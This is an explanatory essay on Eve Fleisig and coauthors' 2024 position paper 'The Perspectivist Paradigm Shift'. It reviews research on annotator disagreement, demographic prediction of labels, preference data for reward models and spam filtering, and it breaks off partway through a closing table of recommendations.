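# "The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift" by Eve Fleisig and coauthors: What Disagreement in Human Labels Means

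## The paper, and what disagreement between annotators can mean

Many machine learning systems learn from examples that people have labeled. An annotator might read a comment and mark it as hateful or harmless, or compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one. Developers usually give each example to several annotators, who often disagree. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) ask what developers should do about this disagreement.

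Eve Fleisig and Dan Klein of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the paper with Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft Research Montréal and Zeerak Talat of the Mohamed Bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. They presented it in Mexico City in June 2024 at NAACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics. It is a position paper that reports no experiment, and they describe it as "not a comprehensive meta-analysis or literature review". Its factual claims therefore rest on the studies it cites, and it contributes the argument that connects them.

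Fleisig reprinted the paper in her May 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations*, where she describes language models as a combination of prediction and aggregation. Aggregation gets less attention than prediction and "tends to go unspoken", she writes, although many documents feed a single response and feedback from many users shapes a single model. The 2024 paper deals with a small, well-defined case of aggregation, in which several people label one item and the dataset keeps one label.

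### Two ways to treat a split vote

Suppose five annotators decide whether a comment is hateful. Under a majority vote, a comment that three of them find hateful gets the same label as one that all five find hateful. If annotators give ratings instead, say from 0 to 4, developers usually take the mean. Both methods are forms of aggregation, and the result is the ground truth, the single label that developers train a model to reproduce and later score it against. Aggregation makes sense for easy questions. If nearly everyone names Rome as the capital of Italy, an annotator who names Milan was probably not paying attention, and the vote removes the mistake. Developers therefore tend to read high agreement as a sign of good data.

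In what Fleisig and colleagues call the longstanding paradigm, developers collect several labels per item and aggregate them to recover an underlying ground truth. In the perspectivist paradigm, researchers keep the variation among labels and treat it as information. They may train a model on each annotator's labels separately, or on the label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label.

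Basile, Cabitza and colleagues had already proposed "data perspectivism", in a weak and a strong version, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021). A weak perspectivist gathers many labels per item but may still reduce them to one by a vote. A strong perspectivist keeps all the labels through training and testing. By Fleisig and colleagues' definitions, though, a weak perspectivist who uses a vote at the end to recover a true label still works in the longstanding paradigm.

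Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, supplied another term that the field now uses, "human label variation", for differences between labels that a careful person could plausibly give. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the two views cannot both hold, and often they can. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. The definition is clear, but applying it requires someone to judge which labels are plausible, and Plank lists separating errors from signal among the open problems.

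"Paradigm shift" overstates what has happened so far. Plank wrote in 2022 that aggregation was still the most common way to handle variation. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, still thought it necessary to argue that people construct ground truths, and that the field does not say enough about how it constructs them.

### Distance from the average

Under the longstanding paradigm, an annotator who dissents seems unreliable. Fleisig and colleagues attribute this partly to the two meanings of "bias", which in statistics is the difference between an estimate's expected value and the true value, and in ordinary speech is prejudice against a person or group. Researchers count dissent as statistical bias, and those who confuse the two meanings then treat the dissenter as prejudiced.

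Suppose five annotators rate how offensive a post is, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). They answer 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4, so the mean is 1. The annotator who answered 4 is three points from the mean, and the others are all within one point of it. That annotator is also the only one of the five who belongs to the target group, the people the post is about.

If the mean counts as the truth, the annotator who answered 4 is off by three points, but that does not show that the annotator is prejudiced. The post may contain a coded insult that the other four have never seen. In that case, the outlier understood the post, and the mean mostly reflects the others' unfamiliarity with the insult. A quality filter that drops the rating farthest from the mean would then delete the best-informed one, and the average of the remaining four would fall to 0.25.

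That doesn't mean the annotator is right, either. Members of a target group can misread a post or click carelessly, and another member might have answered 0. The same five numbers could come about whether the dissenter is well informed or is a spam annotator, someone who answers without doing the task. To tell the two apart, a developer needs more evidence, such as further ratings from the target group or the same person's answer to the same post on another day. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023) surveys the field's use of such repeat labels.

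Even in the statistical sense, "biased" is an imprecise word for this annotator. A single rating three points from the mean may be chance, and the gap would have to persist on average over many posts to count as bias. Whether the annotator is biased also depends on whose opinion the developer wants to estimate. If the developer wants the average view of the target group, the people who answered 0 may be the biased ones.

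Fleisig and colleagues also blame a narrow idea of expertise. Developers readily recruit doctors to label scans and fluent speakers to judge translations, but they rarely recruit people for their lived experience, according to Kapania and colleagues (2023), whom the paper cites. If only formal training counts as knowledge, a layperson's disagreement can only be explained as carelessness or prejudice.

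Some evidence suggests that experience informs labels. In the dissertation, Fleisig describes a study by Patton and colleagues (2019) of gang-related tweets, in which people familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgments than annotators without that background. She also describes an experiment by Sap and colleagues (2019) on African American English. Annotators were less likely to find a text offensive once they learned that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. A speaker of the dialect would often not need to be told. Because knowledge lowered the ratings in that experiment, a lone 0 among 4s can deserve as much attention as a lone 4 among 0s. These studies are evidence about who knows more, but they cannot settle the moral question of whether the people a post attacks should also have more say because they bear the harm.

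### Missing context

Annotators may also disagree because they are answering different questions. They often see a sentence with no hint of who wrote it or what the label is for, so each annotator guesses.

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people label an item differently depending on the label's purpose. They wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a comment policy for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features. For each rule, 20 crowdworkers judged each of 2,000 images or short texts under each of two conditions. In one condition, participants never saw the rule and only reported whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if a participant reported any of the three. In the other condition, participants read the rule and decided whether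 the item broke it.

Participants were less willing to declare a violation than to report the features that constitute one, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Models trained on the feature reports found too many violations. The loss in accuracy was as large as when the researchers corrupted 20 to 40% of the training labels.

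Fleisig and colleagues take this to suggest that annotators weigh consequences, such as the penalty for someone who breaks a dress code. Balagopalan and colleagues offer a similar reading as one possible interpretation. They tested a rival explanation, that people who read the rule simply knew more about the situation. Another group of participants reported features after learning the setting, such as an office or school for the clothes, and their answers still differed from the judgments of violation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that whether a feature is present and whether it is forbidden are different questions than that a lack of background information causes disagreement. If a task does not make clear which question to answer, some annotators will probably answer one and some the other, though the experiment did not measure that.

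Crowdworkers themselves want to know more about their tasks. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed people who work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They received 207 responses and discarded 59 as spam or incomplete. Workers often said they were confused by sentiment analysis and subjective ratings. For such questions, 69.1% wanted to know the purpose, 50.0% wanted context (the 2024 paper has "over 50%"), and 34.9% wanted to know which platform the annotations would be used on.

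The survey records what workers want, but it is less clear that getting it would make them agree more. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of machine translation by Popović (2021) in which detailed instructions raised agreement. But Huang and colleagues point out that showing annotators more of the surrounding text can increase disagreement. A developer who adds context should expect labels that better fit the intended question, but not necessarily more agreement among annotators.

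### Questions that look objective

Fleisig and colleagues argue that no clear set of tasks is free of disagreement, which extends beyond matters of taste and offense. It also appears in tasks that seem to be matters of logic, such as natural language inference, where annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Plank reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data for this task. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, point to frequent disagreement even over parts of speech. They attribute disagreement to differences between people, to ambiguity in the item, and to circumstances, since the same person may answer differently at another time.

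Plank gives "Does this image contain a bird?" as a question on which people agree so well that a single ground truth makes sense. The title of Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023), *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, points to a counterexample. If the image shows a painting of a bird, one careful annotator may say yes and another no. Citing the same work, Fleisig and colleagues add that people in different regions use different names for the same object.

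From such cases they conclude that sometimes there is no ground truth to find, which can happen in two ways. The question may be underspecified, as with the painted bird, where a developer can end the dispute by adding "count paintings" to the instructions. Or the annotators may understand the question and still differ, because reasonable people disagree about, say, whether a joke is offensive. Clarifying the question won't settle that unless the annotators are told to apply someone else's opinion. A three-to-two vote looks the same in both cases, but a developer should rewrite an underspecified question and keep both answers when there is a real difference of opinion.

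Some disagreement fits neither description. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn*, Basile and colleagues collect examples from medicine. They report agreement as kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischemia, a shortage of blood supply, from recordings of brain activity. But a patient either has ischemia or does not. The raters may disagree because the task is hard, and a better test could show that some of them are wrong. Disagreement on apparently objective tasks refutes the idea that only subjective tasks produce it, but it doesn't show that those tasks have no correct answer.

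Högberg and colleagues would go further and say that every ground truth reflects human choices, even one that comes from instruments. One of their examples is a widely used mushroom dataset whose labels derive from a field guide. The poisonous class includes mushrooms of "unknown edibility", and the dataset no longer shows which ones they were. Models trained on it have learned this cautious editorial decision as if it were a fact about the mushrooms. This is a good reason to document how a dataset was made, but it does not make all labels equally good. Once the categories are fixed, labeling a deadly mushroom "edible" is an error.

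### Disagreement in the data behind chatbots

Fleisig and colleagues draw many of their examples from classification tasks such as hate speech detection. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for adapting language models to their users. Annotators judge a model's answers to a prompt, often by comparing two of them. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good an answer is. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model misrepresents a split among the annotators, this training passes the mistake on to the language model.

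Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how common such splits are in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By that standard, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the items with high disagreement, so the researchers had to restore them.

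They then sorted a hand-labeled sample of diverging pairs into ten causes:

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
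| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have more than one cause. Both reasons for lacking a ground truth appear here. About a fifth of the diverging pairs involve an underspecified prompt. For example, when a user asks a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other starts acting as one. Differences of taste are more common, especially over length. Neither reader is mistaken if one wants a short answer about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace and the other wants 356 words.

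Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. The direction of this finding is believable, but their method favors it. The researchers assigned the causes themselves, and none of their ten categories covers an annotator who clicked without reading. The "Errors" category refers to mistakes in the chatbot's answer, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. Two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or format, so the researchers could find a plausible motive even for a random click. They also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappa just under 0.6.

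The finding about reward models does not depend on those categories. The common Bradley-Terry method gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Suppose three of four annotators prefer A. If developers take the majority vote first, the training data shows only that A won, and training pushes the probability toward 1, as it would if all four had preferred A. Training on all four votes should in principle pull the probability toward 0.75, a score difference of about 1.1.

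Zhang and colleagues tried both, with reward models built on a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and neither version could tell pairs of answers that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. On MultiPref, the models scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all the labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An alternative that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, so that a divisive answer can have a wide spread, scored 0.615, which is still closer to guessing than to reliable detection. It was as good as the standard model at predicting which answer people preferred. Keeping every vote was therefore not enough by itself; the model also needed a way to represent the split.

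Developers also use language models as judges to decide which of two systems' answers is better. Zhang and colleagues tested one such judge on MultiPref, and it picked a winner in 73.8% of the diverging pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. They also inspected the 50 prompts that one of their models rated as most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge chose the answer that complied every time. A chatbot that refuses whenever some users would want it to refuse would therefore lose points on all 21.

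## Whether demographics can stand in for viewpoints

A dataset that keeps every annotator's label doesn't show why they chose it. Developers often look to demographics for an explanation, because a short form can collect an annotator's age, gender, race and education. If people with the same demographic profile gave similar labels, a developer could recruit a few from each group, or predict how a group would label a text that none of its members had seen.

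Fleisig and colleagues accept that demographic differences cause disagreement but write that these differences "only partly explain" it. They think perspectivist researchers often assume that demographics explain more. Disagreement also comes from other sources, such as opinions about online abuse and differences in language. Miceli and Posada (2022), whom they cite, describe Venezuelan workers who made "errors" in labeling images because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. Fleisig and colleagues still hold that developers should hear from people of different backgrounds "regardless of the predictive power of demographics".

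These claims are compatible because they answer different questions, as do many studies that seem to conflict over demographics. One question is whether women as a group rate a post as more offensive, on average, than men do. Another is whether knowing that an annotator is a woman helps predict her individual rating. A third is whether the annotators should include women at all, which is a question of fairness that neither measurement can settle.

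### Group averages and individual labels

If 100 women and 100 men judge a post, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men call it offensive, the gap is probably real, since chance alone would produce one this large in fewer than one sample in 100. But a developer who predicts "offensive" for every woman and "not offensive" for every man will be wrong about 80 of the 200 people, compared with 100 if the developer ignores gender. Gender accounts for 4% of the variance in these labels. If 70 women and 55 men had called the post offensive, the best guess for everyone would be "offensive", and knowing an annotator's gender would not change any prediction.

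The ecological fallacy, which Robinson described in 1950, is the mistake of inferring one person's view from a group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to annotators. They note that white annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but that this does not mean every white annotator is.

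Recent studies find differences between group averages, though mostly small ones. *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026) asked 543 people in Britain and the United States which of ten social meanings, such as support or conflict, they saw in comments from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. Across 28,775 annotations, gender, age and education had modest effects, and the platform mattered more than any of them. Men chose 1.83 labels per comment and women 1.70. In a sample this large the difference is highly statistically significant, but it is almost useless for predicting how many labels a particular man will choose. People of the same gender also did not reliably agree with each other more than the whole group did. On whether a Reddit comment conveyed knowledge, agreement (kappa) was 0.32 among women, 0.25 among men and 0.29 overall.

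The pattern is similar for posts about American elections in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026). On a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), the association between labels and the annotator's area of residence was between 0.08 and 0.15, and the association with education was at most 0.13. The invented example above, with its gap of 20 percentage points, would score 0.2. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) identifies ethnicity and gender as consistent sources of polarization in labels for toxicity and hate speech.

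Combining identities can reveal differences that don't show up in single attributes. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults. It predicts which of two audiences, such as Democratic women and Republican men, will view an image more favorably. The identities that divide people vary from image to image. The classifier can help someone judge how each party will receive a protest photograph, but it does not predict how a particular Republican man will rate it.

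None of these results contradicts Fleisig and colleagues, who never denied that group averages differ. To refute their claim that demographics only partly explain disagreement, a study would have to show that demographics explain nearly all of it.

### Predicting how the target group would rate a text

A year before the position paper, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tried to predict individual ratings to catch texts that most annotators consider harmless but the target group finds offensive. Their data came from Kumar and colleagues (2021), who had five people rate each of 107,620 online comments for toxicity. Each annotator rated about 20 comments and answered questions about their demographics and life online.

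The system has two parts. The first, built on the language model GPT-2, predicts which groups a text may harm. The second, built on a smaller model called RoBERTa, predicts one annotator's rating of the text from 0 to 4. Its input is a sentence about the annotator's online habits and opinions, a sentence about the annotator's demographics, and the text itself. For a new text, the system predicts the target group, finds the annotators who belong to it, and predicts how each would rate the text. A developer could then send the text to a human moderator if the target group's predicted ratings conflict with the majority's.

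For a baseline, the researchers trained a model on the text alone to predict the average rating, so it makes the same prediction for every annotator. The table gives the mean absolute error for individual ratings and for the variance among the annotators of a comment:

| Information given to the model | Individual ratings | Variance among annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Text and annotator ID | 0.92 | 1.11 |
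| Text and demographics | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Text and survey about life online | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Text, demographics and survey | 0.69 | 0.78 |

With both kinds of information, the error fell by 22% for individual ratings and by 33% for variance. For the target group's average rating, it fell from 0.76 to 0.59, also 22%. However, this last test used target groups the system had predicted. On 100 comments the researchers checked by hand, the system listed exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time. It therefore probably predicted ratings for some people whom the comments didn't attack.

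The survey answers predicted ratings as well as the demographics did. The questions covered which kinds of sites people use, whether they have seen or received toxic comments, and whether they consider such comments a problem. A model given only each annotator's race, social media use, and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem also reached 0.79. A developer could therefore predict ratings about as well without asking about sexual orientation or religion. But the survey cannot establish who belongs to a target group, so the full system still needs demographic data to decide whose ratings to predict.

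The 2024 paper cites this study when it describes race as an important factor for hate speech, unlike gender and education. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. When the researchers added one fact at a time, the error was 0.88 with race and 1.0 with either gender or education. Race gave the lowest error of the demographic facts, but it only matched the error of the model given no information about the annotator. The benefit appeared when race was combined with the two survey answers, and the experiment doesn't isolate how much of it came from race.

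### Recognizing the group or the person

It is also unclear whether the full model learned about groups at all. The researchers split the data by comment, so most annotators in the test set had probably labeled other comments in the training data. Fewer than 9% of the distinct profiles, which combined demographics and survey answers, belonged to more than one annotator. Because a profile that only one person has identifies that person, the model may have learned how individual annotators label without learning anything about people of the same age or race.

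In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared demographics with individual identity as predictors of how people label text. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 to predict each annotator's label from the text alone, from the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and an arbitrary ID number, which let the model link labels from the same person.

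For annotators whose other labels were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions, but the annotator's ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial further gain. For new annotators, demographics made a negligible difference. The researchers then compared known annotators who had a unique combination of attributes with those who had a common one. Demographics helped most for the unique combinations and brought no consistent gain for the others, because the model had mostly used demographics to recognize individuals.

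This seems to conflict with the 2023 results, in which adding IDs raised the error from 0.88 to 0.92. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their model made poor use of the IDs because they are arbitrary numbers. They also report that on the same data, a system by Gordon and colleagues (2022) had an error of 0.81 with demographics and 0.61 with IDs added. The annotators' own labels evidently contained a lot of information that the 2023 model didn't use.

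The model with three facts per annotator is better evidence that background helps. On average, 31 annotators shared each possible combination of answers, so the model could rarely identify an individual, and it still reduced the error by 10%. But one of those facts is an opinion and another is a habit, which supports the 2024 paper's advice to look beyond demographics.

In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether knowing a person's demographic group helps a model predict their labels once it can learn from that person's own labels. They took 5,002 annotators from the same toxicity data and gave each one a separate output layer in the model. Then they added a layer shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random. The model's predictions were no better with the real groups than with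 shuffled groups or no groups. For women, the scores out of 100 were 62.25 with real groups, 62.41 with shuffled groups and 62.23 without groups.

The 2024 paper cites this as evidence that none of the four attributes predicts disagreement effectively on its own. But the experiment showed only that adding the attributes did not detectably improve predictions based on a person's own labels. It did not compare demographics with text alone, and it left out race. Orlikowski and colleagues say that their results do not refute the usefulness of demographics, and they expect groups to matter more when the texts are about those groups.

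In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) use the same toxicity data, plus a hate speech dataset, and reach a different conclusion. They object that the 2023 experiment used one attribute at a time and trained each annotator's layer on only about 20 labels. Their model combines many attributes and learns similar representations for annotators who label alike. On hate speech it scored 0.725 (where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.608 for a model with a separate layer per annotator and 0.415 for a text-only model trained on majority votes.

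Most of that advantage disappears when the text-only model is better. With a different text encoder, the text-only model scored 0.698 and the demographic one 0.708. On toxicity, the gain with that encoder was larger, from 0.593 to 0.629. Zhang and Çöltekin also divided the data by text, so nearly every annotator in the hate speech test set also appeared in training, and the combined attributes may again have identified individual annotators. Their objections to the 2023 experiment are fair, but they don't apply to *Beyond Demographics*, which combined four attributes, had no separate layers and still found almost no benefit for new annotators. Zhang and Çöltekin show that rich profiles can help predict the labels of annotators whose other labels were in the training data.

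### How much of a harm rating depends on the person

Fleisig also coauthored the study that comes closest to measuring how much annotators' traits explain their ratings. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 chatbot prompts. Participants rated how harmful a helpful answer would be, from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts. They also recorded ten demographic traits and 21 psychological measures, such as empathy and moral values, and condensed the psychological measures into three factors.

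The annotators' traits alone explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Traits and their interactions, such as the combined effect of politics and experience of online abuse, together explained 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained 27.3%.

The first figure is low partly because of the design, as Li and colleagues point out. A person's traits are the same for all 150 prompts, so they can only explain why one person gives higher ratings than another overall. Most of the variation comes from the prompts, which range from innocent to criminal. If one person rates three prompts 10, 50 and 90 and another rates them 20, 60 and 100, a trait that identifies the stricter person explains all of their disagreement but only 2.3% of the variance in the six ratings. The 2.3% in PluriHarms is likewise a share of the variance in all ratings, not of the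 disagreement between people.

That limit does not apply to interactions between traits and prompts, such as one group reacting more strongly to prompts about child harm. Li and colleagues found several such interactions, all small. A model with traits, prompt features and the interactions between them explained about 30% of the variance. Some of the remaining 70% may come from chance and from aspects of the prompts that the features missed. The rest presumably reflects differences between people that none of the 31 measures captured.

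Other work also suggests that the effect of a trait depends on the item. *Who and What?* (2026) attributes much label variation to individual differences on certain items, and recommends studying annotators and texts together. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of short texts and say which parts of their identity had mattered. Their answers changed with the text, and a fixed list of demographics cannot record that change. People may be wrong about what influenced them, but the finding fits the small interactions in PluriHarms.

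The traits that mattered in PluriHarms were also different from those in the 2023 study:

| Trait | Offensive comments (2023) | Harmful prompts (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Best single demographic predictor | No effect alone, but small interactions with prompt content |
| Gender | Weak | Men gave lower ratings |
| Education | Weak | More educated people gave lower ratings |
| Life online | Opinion on toxic posts was the best single predictor | People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings |

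The difference in tasks may explain part of this, since hate speech is often about race and most requests to a chatbot are not. Also, because most participants were white, Li and colleagues coded race only as white or not white, which could hide differences among the other groups.

Chance is another possible explanation. The statistical model for traits accounted for differences between prompts, but not for differences between people that the traits didn't explain, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about a trait such as education. With only 100 people, a few strict raters who happened to have little education could produce an apparent effect. Neither column reliably indicates which traits will matter in a new task.

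A person's own ratings again helped predict their other ratings. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 prompts as examples, then had it predict each participant's ratings of the other 50. When the examples used the participant's own ratings, the average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. With everyone's average ratings it was 0.254, hardly better than the 0.263 without any examples.

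Li and colleagues connect this improvement to their findings about traits, but GPT-4.1 received no traits in this test. Some of the gain may have a simple cause, such as the model learning that a participant rates everything highly. An error of 20 points is still large for a model that had seen 100 of the person's ratings. The test also doesn't show whether a chatbot should adapt to each user's judgments.

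### Representation without prediction

Fleisig and colleagues think recruiting annotators from different groups is worthwhile even if demographics predict little, for two reasons. People of different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree, and groups may differ on particular topics even when they agree on most items. The first reason is moral, so no result about prediction can refute it, and the weak results above are all compatible with the second, which is factual.

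Suppose two groups of equal size label 100 posts and respond identically to 95 of them. The other five contain a slur against one of the groups, and 90% of that group but only 10% of the other call them offensive. Knowing an annotator's group raises the accuracy of predicting their labels from 50% to 90% on those five posts, but by only two percentage points over all 100. A researcher who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that group membership hardly matters, even though the groups strongly disagree about the posts containing the slur.

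There is some evidence that real annotators behave like this. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues (2022) in which people from certain groups, such as LGBTQ annotators, tended to find content attacking their own group more toxic.

Demographics predict labels only weakly because members of the same group label differently, so a developer who wants to represent a group needs to hear from several of its members. Asking a language model to answer as a member of the group does not provide the same information. In 2023, Fleisig and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own system. They wrote that predicting a group's opinion risks treating the group as a monolith and is no substitute for including enough of its members in the data.

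## Keeping dissent without keeping bad data

Developers who merge labels can use agreement to check quality and drop annotators who often dissent. Developers who want to preserve dissent need a different check, because some annotators who disagree with everyone else are spammers. Plank's concept of human label variation assumes that annotators usually give their best judgment, but annotators paid by the item have a reason not to. Fleisig and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that developers will make limited use of perspectivist methods until they can maintain quality without discarding disagreement.

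### A personal truth plus error

Survey researchers and psychologists have long separated what people think from what they put on a form. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply this idea to annotation. They write the label that annotator i considers right for item j as

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the interpretation that people share, and δ_ij is the annotator's stable deviation from it. Labels also contain error, because some items are hard for everyone, some annotators regularly miss things like sarcasm, and anyone can make mistakes when tired.

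In the earlier example, an annotator rated a post 4 when the mean was 1. If 1 is also the shared interpretation, and we treat the parts of a rating as simple numbers, the 3-point difference could be entirely personal deviation or entirely error, and the distance from the mean would be the same. A second rating on another day would probably expose a lapse, but an annotator with a lasting bad habit would repeat the rating, as would one with a real conviction. To detect a bad habit, a developer needs the annotator's reasons or questions with known answers.

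Chew and colleagues tested their model on VariErr, a natural language inference dataset in which four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. Two months later, the same four people judged whether the explanations made sense, without knowing who had written them. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high as on other items. Yet the odds that annotators later rejected their own labels were about a third lower on ambiguous items, so they seem to have chosen one reading and stood by it. Both figures should be treated with some caution because the researchers inferred which items were ambiguous from the annotations.

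Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better than a single shared one. Part of their evidence is that certain pairs of annotators consistently accepted each other's reasoning. That effect was smaller than the differences between items or between strict and lenient judges, and it was observed among only four people. As Chew and colleagues acknowledge, two annotators may also agree because both use the same faulty shortcut.

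### What spam filters remove

Few datasets include a second round of judgments, so developers often look for spam in the labels alone. In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested how well this works. They needed datasets that still contained the spammers' answers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. One was DICES-350, in which 123 annotators rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and 19 counted as spammers. The other was Huang and colleagues' survey of Mechanical Turk workers, in which 207 respondents answered 16 opinion questions on a seven-point scale, and 40 counted as spammers.

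The researchers compared three ways to score annotators:

- MACE is a statistical model that estimates each annotator's competence. It assumes that on each item an annotator either gives the one correct label or spams, which means drawing an answer from a personal set of habits. The model has no third option for an honest person who sees the item differently.
- CrowdTruth multiplies two scores, one for agreement with other annotators and one for agreement with the combined label. Disagreement on ambiguous items counts for less.
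- Cohen's kappa served as a plain agreement score, which the researchers averaged over each annotator's pairings with all the others.

They then removed the lowest-scoring annotators, a few more at a time, and compared the results with random removal.

A developer who removes nobody classifies 85% of the DICES annotators and 81% of the survey respondents correctly, because those are the shares who are not spammers. A filter improves on this only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On the survey, no filter met this condition at any setting. On DICES, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2 to 4%, while CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody as it removed more annotators.

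Heavier filtering also distorted the data. The variety of labels on each item generally shrank, fastest under CrowdTruth, and the average label eventually moved away from the average among genuine annotators. On the survey, the average hardly changed until about 5% of respondents had been removed, so the researchers recommend removing fewer than 5%. This protects dissenters but removes little of the spam. Five percent of the DICES annotators is six people, so even a perfect filter would leave 13 of the 19 spammers.

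The filters failed partly because they look for the wrong behavior. Most of the real spammers gave a mix of answers much like everyone else's, and the few who stood out gave nearly the same answer throughout. The researchers also added two kinds of artificial spammer to the data, some who answered at random and some who always gave the most common answer. All three methods were good at finding the random spammers. CrowdTruth and kappa could not find the others, because anyone who always gives the most common answer agrees with many other annotators. MACE found all of these on DICES, since it can learn an annotator's favorite answer, but it failed on the survey, where genuine answers clustered around the same value.

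The evidence comes from only two datasets, and nobody knows for certain who the spammers were. The original researchers identified them from attention checks, metadata and labeling behavior. If they treated identical answers as a sign of spam, the finding that detectable spammers give fixed answers is partly circular. The finding that agreement scores favor anyone who picks the most common answer avoids this problem because it comes from the artificial spammers.

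"The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift" (2024) suggests checking whether annotators agree with themselves when they see an item again, instead of whether they agree with others. That would expose people who click at random, since they would repeat a yes-or-no answer only half the time. But it could keep someone who always answers "No" and drop honest people who changed their answers on hard items. *Consistency is Key* found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks, according to *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field by Xu and Jurgens (2026). The 2025 experiments did not include a filter for self-consistency, so its effect on these groups is an inference.

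Other checks in the 2024 paper would cover this gap. Developers can mix in control questions on which no reasonable person would disagree, measure how long people take, or hold qualifying rounds before the main task. Some control questions need a correct answer other than "No", or the person who always answers "No" will pass them all. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues also recommend test questions and metadata, but tested neither.

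### Recruiting annotators and recording what they did

Removing spam does not fix an unrepresentative pool of annotators. A 2016 Pew study that the 2024 paper cites found that Mechanical Turk workers in the United States were younger and more often white than the population. Small samples add chance error. If a tenth of the population belongs to the group that a post attacks, five randomly chosen annotators will include no member of that group 59% of the time. Because platforms often don't limit how much one person may label, a few workers can supply most of a dataset. These problems also matter to developers in the longstanding paradigm, since a majority vote among unrepresentative annotators is a poor estimate of what most of the population thinks.

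Fleisig and colleagues make recommendations for each stage of the work:

| Stage | Recommendation | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Before labeling | State any limits on acceptable answers, and list likely causes of disagreement | Unstated rules and avoidable confusion |
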